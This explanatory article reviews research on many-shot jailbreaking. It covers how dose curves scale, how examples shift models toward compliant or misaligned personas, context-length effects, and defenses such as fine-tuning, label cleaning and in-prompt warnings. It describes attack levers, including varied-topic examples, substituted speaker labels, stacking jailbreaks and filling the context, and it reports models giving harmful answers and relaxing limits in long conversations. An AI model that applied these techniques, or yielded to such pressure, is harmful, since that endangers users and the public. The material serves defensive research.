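Wolf and colleagues estimated the lengths the theory implies for Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model from Meta. They couldn't extract an actual ill-behaved component, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in. For the behaviors they tested, they estimated ln(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, these ranges imply a length of 1 to 7 sentences. When they fed the chat model text from the disagreeable copy, the two models' outputs converged with a fitted length of about 3 sentences, similar to the length at which the chat model's own answers turned disagreeable.

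Three sentences is far less than the roughly one hundred exchanges it took to get Claude 2.0 to comply with some malicious requests. The experiments differ in almost every respect, including the model, the origin of the text and the behavior, and disagreeable remarks about oneself are presumably easier to elicit than instructions for a crime. Still, the theorem predicts only how the number of sentences depends on w and β, so the number itself has to be measured.

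The same mathematics covers more complicated cases. If the developer samples several answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so choosing the best of 100 adds less than one sentence when β is 5. A preset prompt that encourages good behavior increases the guaranteed length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to add more text to outweigh them.

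### Which formula fits best?

The comparison by Arora and colleagues includes two formulas that describe the curve without explaining it: the bounded power law and the logistic curve. For a falling NLL, they can be written as

bounded: NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

logistic: NLL = C/(1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K

The two formulas differ only in the position of the 1, which is inside the power in the bounded law and outside it in the logistic curve. When α is 1, they are identical. Since the formulas are so similar, it isn't surprising that noisy data can't distinguish them. In the logistic curve, n_c is the number of shots at which the NLL has fallen halfway to its floor.

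The Bayesian law forecasts better than the power law on artificial data (an error of 0.0493 against 0.0621), partly because of a choice that does not follow from Bayes' theorem. The data came from five random processes, and the full Bayesian law needs a separate probability for every pairing of processes, which makes 31 parameters in total. Arora and colleagues reduced these to 16 by requiring some of the probabilities to be equal. A different reduction raised the forecasting error to 0.0603, about the same as the power law, and the full version had the largest error, 0.1820. The evidence therefore favours one reduced version of the law over the alternatives, which is weaker than evidence for Bayesian learning in general.

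Checks on some of the fitted values were more encouraging. The five processes were equally common in the training data, and the priors the researchers recovered from the curves were noisy but roughly equal. Longer examples, which contain more information, also tended to produce a higher efficiency coefficient. So the parameters seem to correspond to something real, at least on artificial data.

The logistic curve, which nobody derived from a theory of learning, had the best average fit on the seven real models. Its average error was 16.0%, compared with 16.3% for the Bayesian law, and this was one of the few statistically significant differences. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, but say they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners.

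### Why do later examples count for less?

Sampled answers are a more direct test of the idea that every example multiplies the odds by the same number. For deceptive requests to Claude 2.0, the percentages that Anil and colleagues report can be converted into odds, and from these one can calculate the average multiplier for each additional example:

| Range of shots | Average multiplier of the odds per added example |
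|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 1.23 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.08 |
| 32 to 64 | 1.03 |
| 64 to 128 | 1.01 |
| 128 to 205 | 1.01 |

The first value is unreliable because the rate at 8 shots seems to rest on three harmful answers. But the decline continues through 128 shots, and assuming a maximum rate of 75% hardly changes it, so a constant multiplier doesn't describe these data.

One explanation is that later examples carry less evidence. The half-dose formula of Bigelow and colleagues follows from an equation that includes this effect:

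log odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and, as before, b stands for the starting log odds, γ for the weight of the evidence and α for how quickly it loses force. With α at zero, this is the Bayesian law's constant multiplier. With α at 0.5, a hundred examples provide only ten times as much evidence as one.

They apply the discount because an example surprises the model less when many similar ones have come before it. They assume that this surprise falls as a power of the example's position in the prompt, and summing it over all N examples gives N^(1−α). This assumption comes from earlier measurements, including those of Anil and colleagues. The formula combines the power law with Bayes' theorem but doesn't explain why surprise follows a power law.

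The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted also conflicts with the power law at high doses. In the earlier imaginary model, with b = −13.8, γ = 2, α = 0.5 and a half-dose of about 48, the NLL of a one-word answer would fall from about 0.002 at 100 shots to about 4 trillionths at 400. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor would only halve it over that range. Both curves would be at practically 100% on a plot of probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues fitted probabilities at up to 128 shots, so their close fit can't settle which formula is right about the tail. Anil and colleagues found straight lines for the personality questions over several orders of magnitude of NLL, which favours the power law in the tail.

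The formula does make a prediction that the other accounts don't, about what happens when examples are combined with activation steering. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues built the vector from the difference between the model's activations on questions paired with the target persona's answers and on the same questions with the opposite answers. If steering changes the starting odds and examples add evidence, their effects on the log odds should simply add up:

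log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering and a is a fitted constant. In the invented case above, steering that adds 6.9 to the log odds would cut the half-dose from 48 examples to 12.

They tested this with 33 steering strengths and 25 shot counts between 0 and 128. The predicted half-doses correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and at 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B. When steering strength is plotted against shot count, answers that match the persona fill one region and default answers fill the other, with a narrow boundary between them. Near the boundary, a small change in either quantity can switch most of the answers.

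The formula is smooth, although Bigelow and colleagues call these regions phases and describe the change between them as sudden. In the invented case without steering, the probability of a non-default answer rises from 10% at 34 shots to 90% at 64. That is fast on an axis that runs to 128, but it still takes 30 examples. Whether the change is sudden or smooth makes little difference to a safety test, since about 95% of answers would be default at 30 shots and only about 5% at 70.

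Additivity holds only within limits. Very strong steering broke the models' behavior, and their answers drifted towards chance (50%) even after long prompts full of examples. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The theory also allows only two options, the persona or its absence, and it fits averages of many answers better than the raw data.

### Could the average be misleading?

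The multiplier could also decline without any loss of force. The measured rate is an average over many requests, and the average curve can have a shape that no individual request's curve has.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the curve's shape for repeated attempts, where an attacker tries the same harmful request many times and needs to succeed only once. Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. This is odd because, if each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

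The average failure rate can follow a power law even though each request's failure rate falls exponentially, if some requests are harder than others. Suppose that p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the requests. The average chance that all k attempts fail is then 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. By comparison, a request with p = 0.5 would fail nine times in a row only 0.2% of the time. Easy requests succeed almost at once, so the average increasingly depends on a shrinking group of very hard ones, which slows its decline to a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then.

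They checked this on 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, using data from the Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini families and Llama 3 8B Instruct. For every prompt, the curve fell exponentially, as the calculation implies. The average followed a power law for all the models except Llama 3 8B Instruct, for which it fell faster. That exception supports the explanation, because every prompt succeeded against this model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average's decline.

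These results concern repeated attempts, which are independent of one another, whereas the examples (shots) in a prompt all act on the same answer. But the same averaging argument applies. Once the target task is the likely one, the Bayesian law implies that the NLL of a single request approaches its floor exponentially as examples are added. If this rate differs between requests, and enough of them have rates close to zero, their average NLL will follow a power law.

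Sampled rates can mislead in the same way. If requests fell into five equal groups, and the model switched quickly from refusal to compliance at around 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 shots respectively, the average compliance rate would climb by roughly 20 percentage points with each doubling. The multiplier calculated from that average would shrink as in the table above, even though the change was not gradual for any single request. The rate for deceptive requests to Claude 2.0 rose by 12 to 18 points per doubling between 16 and 128 shots, which is fairly close to this pattern.

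Separate curves for each request would help decide between the two explanations. If examples lose force, the curve for a single request should show the same declining multiplier as the average. If the requests are simply unequal, each curve should be much steeper than the average, and the half-doses should be widely spread. Anil and colleagues kept the final questions the same as they added examples, so their design would allow this analysis, but they published only average curves. Separate curves could also improve forecasts. For repeated attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the exponent from a fitted distribution of success rates across requests. In simulations, their estimate had about a tenth of the relative error of one from a line fitted to the average.

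## Which features of the examples matter besides their number?

Two prompts with the same number of examples can have very different effects, depending on what the examples contain. Comparing such prompts helps to show what the examples displace. If compliant answers about one kind of harm make a model comply with requests for every kind, they have probably changed something general, such as the character in which the model answers. If they only make it comply with similar requests, they may have weakened only its refusals on that topic.

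### Examples on a different topic

Anil and colleagues tested whether the examples must come from the same category of misuse as the final request, using Claude 2.0. All the final requests were about deception. The attack failed when the examples came only from the discrimination category. When they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with deception examples. The team also found that varied examples mattered in a separate test on HarmBench.

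Deception was a favourable case. When Anil and colleagues left each of the four categories out of the examples in turn, the rate of harmful answers was lower than with matched examples for most of the omitted categories, though it still rose steadily with the number of examples. They say the overall pattern holds for most categories, but the only curve they published for narrow examples is for discrimination and deception.

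These results fit the idea that the model infers a character from its examples. Suppose it considers two possibilities: a broad assistant that complies with harmful requests in all four categories, and a narrow one that complies only when the request is about discrimination. If conversations with the broad assistant cover the four categories equally, each discrimination example is four times as likely to come from the narrow one. After ten examples, the evidence favours the narrow assistant by about a million to one. A single compliant answer to a harmful request in another category rules it out. So a Bayesian learner would generalise from varied examples and not from uniform ones, as long as it treats the questions as evidence as well as the answers.

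However, there are at least three other explanations. One is that each example weakens the model's refusal of similar requests, and a varied set is more likely to include something close to deception. This would also explain why leaving out the matching category usually reduced the effect, whereas a complete change of character should make the topic of the examples nearly irrelevant.

Another possible explanation is that the form of the answers matters. In the samples that Anil and colleagues printed, the answers about deception and illegal goods are numbered instructions, while the one about discrimination is a short essay defending a prejudice. A model that had learned only to write such essays would be little help in planning a fraud. This is a guess based on one sample per category, but it is easy to test by trying examples about illegal goods alone on deception requests. If they worked,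 variety wouldn't be the explanation.

Finally, the model may have learned to answer whatever the user asks, without any change in its traits or values. The shape of the curve can't distinguish this from a change of character, because Anil and colleagues also found power laws when they tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six ordinary datasets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The mismatch tests can't distinguish them either, because every final request was one that the assistant would normally refuse. A test that could would need final questions that the assistant would normally answer.

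### Narrow examples with broad effects

Researchers first studied these questions in fine-tuned models. The insecure-code result mentioned earlier comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), and others have since found the same effect with different training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after training on bad advice in any of several subjects, but not after training on good advice in the same subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Since that model had no trained refusals to lose, a loss of refusals can't be the whole explanation.

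Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these results don't establish what a prompt can do. The closest test with prompts is by Afonin and colleagues. They found that narrow examples can change a model's behavior outside the examples' topic, although with 64 examples the great majority of answers were still fine.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the failure of the discrimination examples in Claude 2.0, because the models differ and the examples had to overcome a refusal for the deception requests but not for the harmless questions. An effect of a few percentage points would also have been hard to see on a plot that runs to 80%.

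The examples do not have to be harmful either. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuning a model on a small set of 19th-century bird names made it behave more generally as though it were living in that century. Berczi, Kim and colleagues obtained a similar effect with a prompt in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers, then tested whether it identified as him. The share of answers in which it did followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50% at about six facts. The model's average alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53.

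Six facts is far fewer than the roughly one hundred exchanges that Claude 2.0 needed for some harmful requests. The models and the responses differ, but so does the amount of information in each example. A few facts about a person's birthplace and career can single out one individual, whereas many different characters could give a harmful answer. The curve also fits the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which the half-dose is smaller when each example provides more evidence.

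The drop in the alignment score is harder to interpret because the score is an average. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, a mean of 53 could come from answers that all score near 53, or from about 42% scoring zero while the rest still score 92. In the second case, most answers to unrelated questions would still come from something like the normal assistant.

Whether this counts as displacing the assistant is also debatable. Replying to a reader, Berczi called the effect "largely role-play", in which the models recognise that the user wants them to take on a persona and work out which one from the examples. He argued that many models still adopt the persona's characteristic behaviour, and that the difference from fine-tuning may only be whether the model is "aware" of playing a character. Both descriptions can be correct, since an assistant playing Hitler on request behaves differently and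 gives a different name, but may still be following what it takes to be the user's wishes. One could test this by asking the model to step out of the role and seeing whether the normal assistant answers.

### Changing the speaker labels

The examples in these prompts usually label each line as the user's or the assistant's. Post-training uses such labels too, so the assistant persona might depend on them. Anil and colleagues tried several alternative labels on the insult questions, which changed the intercept of the power law considerably but left the exponent about the same. If anything, the unfamiliar labels made insults more likely. Anil and colleagues suggest that this is because safety training used the standard format. If so, some of the model's resistance is specific to that format.

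When the exponent is low, a small change in the intercept can greatly change the number of shots needed to reach a given negative log-likelihood (NLL). With a floor of zero, lowering the intercept term C by 10% reduces that number by 19% if the exponent is 0.5, and by 65% if it is 0.1. So two experiments that differ only in their labels could produce quite different half-doses for the same model.

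Anil and colleagues also tested how the model handles unfamiliar speaker labels. From 1,000 conversations, they calculated the average difference between its internal activations at the user's label and at the assistant's. They then replaced the labels in 100 other conversations with unrelated words. Within the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to resemble those at the labels they had replaced. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, although the model initially confused the two speakers in that case. The model can evidently identify the assistant from the pattern of the conversation, so the persona doesn't depend on its usual label. However, the experiment used ordinary conversations, so it provides no direct evidence about harmful ones.

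A prompt can also contain kinds of pressure besides examples. Anil and colleagues found that fewer examples were needed when the prompt also used an unrelated jailbreak technique.

### Does length matter more than content?

The most serious objection to the persona explanation is that long prompts may weaken a model's safety training whatever they contain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, 2025) conclude that context length is the main factor. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, each followed by one of 50 clearly harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers.

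The paper's best evidence comes from harmful examples of different lengths. With 128 long examples filling the 128,000-token window, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers 92% of the time. The rate was 4% with 128 medium-length examples (about 32,000 tokens) and 2% with 128 short ones (about 8,000 tokens). When the examples filled the window, their number mattered less, with rates of 92%, 87% and 64% for 128, 512 and 2,048 examples. These results are a good argument against using the number of examples as the measure of in-context pressure. But longer examples also contain more harmful text, so the results don't show that length matters independently of content.

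Kim and colleagues tried ordinary questions and answers, essays, and meaningless Latin-like text as harmless filler. In the Llama models, this filler often worked at least as well as harmful examples. Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 10% with the medium-length harmful examples, but it reached 22% with ordinary exchanges and 42% with continuous meaningless text. These results are hard to reconcile with the persona explanation, because an ordinary exchange shows a normal assistant and meaningless text shows no character at all.

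The design has a serious problem, though, because every comparison of different content used prompts that opened with an instruction to act as an AI without restrictions. That instruction is itself strong pressure, so the results apply only to filler that follows it. Isolating the effect of length would have required a test with harmless filler after a plain instruction, and Kim and colleagues report none.

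When harmful examples followed a plain instruction, adding more of them had little effect over most of the range. In all six main models, no more than 10% of the answers were harmful at any dose up to 256 examples, or about 64,000 tokens. At 512 examples, which filled the context window, the rate jumped to 92% in Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% in Llama 3.1 70B and 22% in Qwen 2.5 14B, while the other three models stayed below 5%. Models also tend to malfunction when the window is nearly full, and Arora and colleagues discarded the last 10% of it for that reason. A model that stops refusing when its window is full is a safety problem, but the cause may be a general breakdown rather than a new persona.

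Length also doesn't explain the results for short prompts. With the instruction to drop its restrictions, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 3% of the time with no examples and 83% of the time after a single ordinary exchange of about 250 tokens. The rate stayed above 80% up to 8 exchanges, fell to zero at 256, and rose again to 33% at 512. If length weakened the persona, the rate should not fall over most of this range. The decline would make more sense if the instruction lost influence as the added exchanges pushed it further from the final request.

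The results at full length show most clearly that content matters. All the prompts in this table opened with the same instruction and contained about 128,000 tokens:

| Content of the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 harmful exchanges | 85% | 87% | 0% |
| 512 ordinary exchanges | 33% | 71% | 2% |
| Half harmful, half ordinary | 68% | 50% | 0% |
| 512 meaningless exchanges | 76% | 10% | 4% |
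| Essays | 15% | 68% | 0% |
| Continuous meaningless text | 95% | 18% | 5% |

With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so chance can't explain a range of 15% to 95% in one model. Content clearly has an effect when length is held fixed. But the pattern offers little support for the persona explanation, because meaningless text had the largest effect on one model and one of the smallest on another. Nobody seems to have explained these differences well.

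Repetition also matters. At 512 examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers 31% of the time when the harmful examples varied, and 1% when the prompt repeated a single one. With only one harmful example, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 32% of the time on average in this part of the study, with a standard deviation of 31 points across five runs. The runs apparently each used a different example, so the choice of example mattered a lot.

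Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed topics over a single topic. They suggest the results may differ because they used public datasets, while the earlier study generated new examples. The two studies also tested different things, since Kim and colleagues used the same 50 requests throughout and didn't separate those that matched the topic of the examples from those that didn't. Topic still made some difference in their data. When the examples filled the context window, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 43% of the time after examples about discrimination and 100% of the time after examples about crime.

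A comparison with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B suggests why harmless filler can work better than harmful examples. In the base model, harmful examples raised the rate and ordinary ones did not, but instruction tuning reversed this. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, so the tuned model may have learned to treat a run of harmful exchanges as a warning sign. If so, harmful examples have two opposing effects, because they make a compliant character more likely but also signal an attack. Harmless filler has neither effect, so only the opening instruction influences the rate.

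Training of this kind may also explain a gap between the two ways of scoring responses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of the prepared harmful answers fell steadily with more examples, but the share of harmful answers stayed near zero at most doses. A falling NLL is therefore weak evidence that a model is close to its half-dose. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same model highly susceptible at 48 shots, but they used different requests, and Kim and colleagues had kept only requests that several models refused without examples.

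The best evidence against the length objection comes from experiments whose prompts differed far more in content than in length. On Claude 2.0, discrimination examples failed at the same shot counts at which varied examples succeeded, and six short facts about one man were enough to change the identity that Llama 3.3 70B gave. Length can't explain either result. It could still account for part of the effect in prompts that nearly fill the context window. Measuring that part would require a control prompt of equal length, with the same opening instruction but harmless exchanges instead of harmful ones.

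## How far do training and warnings shift the curve?

Developers can try to make a model more resistant by training it further or by adding text to the user's prompt. How much this helps depends on whether it changes the power law's intercept, its exponent, or both. The intercept reflects how unlikely a harmful answer is after one example, and the exponent reflects how quickly further examples make it more likely.

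The invented one-word answer from earlier, with C = 10, an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of zero, had a half-dose of about 208 shots. The table shows how different improvements would change this, assuming 340 tokens per example:

| Change | Half-dose in shots | Length of prompt in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 71,000 |
| C doubled to 20 | 833 | 280,000 |
| Exponent halved to 0.25 | 43,000 | 15 million |
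| Exponent reduced to zero | never reached | – |
| Floor raised to 0.7 | never reached | – |

Doubling C lowers the probability of a harmful answer at one shot from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 485 million, a large improvement on any short test. But it only quadruples the half-dose, which still fits in the longest context windows, which had reached 10 million tokens by 2024. Halving the exponent puts the half-dose beyond those windows but doesn't change the probability at one shot, so a short test would not detect the more valuable improvement.

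Anil and colleagues point out that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the examples with another jailbreak technique. If that technique halved C, it would cancel the first improvement, bringing 833 shots back to 208, and would cut 43,000 shots to about 2,700. A lower exponent therefore leaves a much larger margin but doesn't remove the problem.

### What safety training changed

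Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during ordinary post-training, both while the model learned from example conversations and during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples. Neither lowered the exponent. (One caption in the paper describes the intercept as decreasing, but the text describes an increase, which is what a lower probability of harm means on the scale of the negative log-likelihood, or NLL.)

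A higher NLL doesn't necessarily mean more resistance. Reinforcement learning can change how strongly a model concentrates its probability on its preferred words, which alone could make a prepared answer less likely. Anil and colleagues checked this by rescaling the probabilities of Claude 2.0, and the effect was too small to explain the rise. A change in style could also explain part of the rise for harmful answers, and this is harder to rule out. In a later experiment, reinforcement learning also raised the NLL of prepared harmless answers, possibly because the model's own answers no longer resembled them.

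The team then trained a model on the attack itself. The training prompts contained 1 to 10 examples, in every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and always ended with a harmless reply. After up to about a billion tokens of this training, they tested the model with up to 30 examples. The intercept had risen again but the exponent was largely unchanged, so the training had changed the model's default answer without stopping it from learning from harmful examples. Harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely, because the model already gave such answers without them.

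Training a smaller version of Claude 2.0 with reinforcement learning on attack prompts of up to 10 shots gave much the same result. Anil and colleagues also varied the share of attack prompts in the training mix, up to half, and saw no qualitative difference. They conclude that a lasting solution would have to lower the exponent or raise the floor. However, these tests cover at most a few dozen examples. The NLL of a long answer changes by only a small fraction over that range, so a modest change in the exponent would be hard to see.

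Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the Bayesian law to each version to estimate the probability of the harmful behavior before the examples (the prior) and after them (the posterior). Instruction tuning lowered the prior, both for harmful requests and for three sets of personality questions, but the posterior still approached its maximum with enough examples.

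This posterior is inferred from the fitted curve and is not the rate of harmful answers. That rate stayed near zero at most doses when Kim and colleagues sampled from the same instruction-tuned model. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about what the model can still learn from its prompt than about what it will write.

Arora and colleagues used their toy models to test whether heavier training would have a larger effect. They fine-tuned the models on data from only one of the five random processes, using 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the pre-training data. Small amounts changed the priors but left the models' ability to predict data from the other four processes mostly intact. With larger amounts, the models also gave lower probabilities to data from those four, even after examples had made clear which process was producing it. Larger models needed more training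 before this happened.

In the Bayesian law, the probability of a matching answer cannot exceed P₊, the probability that the target task gives to its own examples. Lowering P₊ raises the floor of the NLL, which is one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues recommend. So enough fine-tuning can in principle do more than shift the intercept. But Arora and colleagues suggest that real models may get too little instruction tuning compared with pre-training.

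Heavier training can also damage behavior that the developer wants to keep. When the same researchers tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, it lowered the probabilities for all five processes, including the preferred one. This hardly matters for a toy model, but a chat model that had lost its knowledge of harmful behavior might also be worse at recognizing it.

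### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. These included attack prompts in which the assistant complies or insults the user many times, then behaves properly in the final reply. The training set also included ordinary conversations and number sequences to preserve the model's other abilities.

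They combined this with cleaning of the input. A company that hosts a model can strip the standard speaker labels from whatever the user submits, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. Half of the attack prompts in the training set used such invented labels, and the researchers tested each version of the model on both kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests:

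| Question set | No defense | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning also changed the exponent. On three of the four sets, the slope became flat or slightly positive, so further examples no longer made the bad answers more likely. Two of these sets came from sources that the researchers had not used in training. But on the first set of harmful requests, which they had used, the slope became only about 40% shallower when the input was cleaned (from −0.022 to −0.013).

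Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the invented labels in their training data. They say that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The number of examples in the training prompts could matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with at least as many examples as they used in the tests. Their results therefore show that training can flatten the curve within the range it covers, but not what happens beyond it.

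For the first set of harmful requests, they extrapolated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That length seemed safely out of reach because their context window was 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues gave the same starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompts of 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could easily test the estimate.

The success of cleaning alone may not carry over to larger models either. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small Llama model resisted partly because it couldn't interpret the unfamiliar labels. Claude 2.0 had no such difficulty and, if anything, gave more insults when the labels changed.

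The fine-tuning did little measured harm. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, did equally well on a task it could only learn from examples in the prompt, and scored 7.73 instead of 7.85 on a test of conversation, a difference within the margin of error. The clearest decline was in long ordinary conversations, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's answer better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists, which the researchers think a larger and more varied training set would fix.

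Some alternatives worked less well or seemed too risky. Adding fixed vectors to the model's activations to mark user and assistant text either had no effect on the attack or also disrupted normal use. Training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies flattened the slope very effectively, perhaps because it sharpened the distinction between the fake and real assistants. Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned this method because the model might also have been learning the harmful behavior.

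### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A developer can also counter the attack by adding text to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0. One put 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before the attacker's examples. The other put a short warning before the examples that the question might be a trick and that the model could refuse, then added a one-sentence reminder after the final request. With 205 harmful examples, the refusals cut the rate of harmful answers from 61% to 54%, while the warning and reminder cut it to 2%.

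The paper's main text describes these as results for deception, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories of misuse. The appendix is probably right, since at 205 shots in the main experiment, the rate averaged 59% across the four categories, compared with 73% for deception alone.

The small effect of the refusals is roughly what we would expect if refusals and compliant answers cancelled out one for one. Twenty refusals would then leave a net 185 harmful examples, and interpolating between the average rates at 128 and 205 shots gives 56% at 185. The measured rate was 54%, well within the margin of error. Anil and colleagues point out that a defender would have to add more refusals whenever the attacker added more examples, which would be impractical.

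The warning was only about 70 words long, in a prompt that may have run to nearly 70,000 tokens, but it reduced the rate to what Claude 2.0 had shown at about 16 shots without a warning. Averaged over the four categories, the half-dose was about 150 shots without the warning and above 205, possibly far above, with it. The half-dose therefore depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the model, and the number of examples can serve as the dose only if everything else in the prompt stays the same.

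Such a large effect has at least two possible explanations. If the model treats examples as evidence about the character it should play, a warning may lead it to read two hundred compliant answers as an attempted trick rather than as evidence of a compliant assistant. The reminder's position may also matter, because it came after the final request, close to where the answer begins, whereas all 20 refusals came before the harmful examples. Testing the opening warning and the closing reminder separately would help distinguish these explanations, but Anil and colleagues only tested them together.

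Newer work suggests that the position of a refusal example matters. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed one harmful question with a refusal after the user's request. They report that this substantially reduced the success of several context-based attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, while preserving the models' general abilities. Their tests included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as small open models. One refusal at the end therefore seems to have been more effective than 20 at the beginning, although the models and requests were different.

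Chen and colleagues' explanation for this is less convincing. They tracked the internal activations for a fixed harmful request as they increased the number of harmful examples from 1 to 16. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the activations moved steadily from a region typical of harmful requests to one typical of harmless requests. They argue that the examples act like a temporary fine-tuning on harmful data, and that the added refusal pushes the request's activations back.

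But their formula divides the total effect by the number of examples, so it doesn't explain why more examples should have more effect. These models also process text from left to right, so text placed after a request can't alter the activations at the request itself, only what comes later, including the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model copies the refusal because it is the most recent reply in the context.

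Instructions at the start of a prompt may also become less effective as the prompt grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared defenses against four known jailbreaks after adding increasing amounts of padding to the prompt. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the developer's text at the beginning of the context, worked well at short lengths, but with enough padding the model was less resistant with the instructions than without them. Defenses that changed the model's activations at every token stayed effective.

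*Constitutional adapters* relates this to earlier evidence that models pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation gets longer. Fading attention could explain why the instructions stopped helping, but not why they eventually made things worse. The result suggests that the closing reminder was probably important to the warning's success on Claude 2.0, where the effect lasted up to 205 shots.

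These results don't establish that a warning would protect a real product. A determined attacker would rewrite the attack to counter the warning, which Anil and colleagues did not do. They also left open how often the warning makes the model refuse harmless requests. This matters because any defense that makes the model refuse nearly everything can reach a 2% attack success rate.

### What developers report about current models

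The effect of a developer's own text is visible in current models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September 2026, reports tests with and without a system prompt. Some of the tests use single requests. In others, a second Claude model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation towards harm over several turns, following a script by the company's policy experts. The table shows the share of harmless answers to single requests and the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout:

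| Test | No system prompt | With the system prompt of claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all areas | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Single requests, child safety | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Conversations, child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 100% |
| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |

The system prompt had little room to improve the results for single requests in the two specific areas, but it made a large difference in conversations. On suicide and self-harm, the share of conversations with a lapse fell from 40% to 6%. The margins of error, 14 and 7 percentage points, are wide but too small to account for the difference. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 0% to 0.34% across all areas.

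The gap between single requests and conversations is harder to interpret. One lapse is enough to fail a conversation, so longer conversations would fail more often even if the model never became easier to persuade. If every turn had the 99.3% success rate of the single requests, about 93% of ten-turn conversations would pass. The measured 60% is much lower, but the scripts may also be harder than the single requests, and the scoring rules differ. Anthropic gives one overall rate for each area of risk, but calculating a half-dose requires rates for each turn. Its tests of harmful requests also don't include prompts with increasing numbers of examples.

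The company's reviewers noticed that in long conversations, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, or helped before establishing what the user wanted. The rates alone wouldn't reveal this weakness. The model also seemed somewhat more willing than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, to accept an academic or historical justification for a harmful request.

Anthropic's cards for other recent models describe small changes from one release to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic, but tended to raise concerns about a user's goal earlier in the conversation. These comparisons help detect a decline between versions, but they reveal little about how much pressure either version can withstand.

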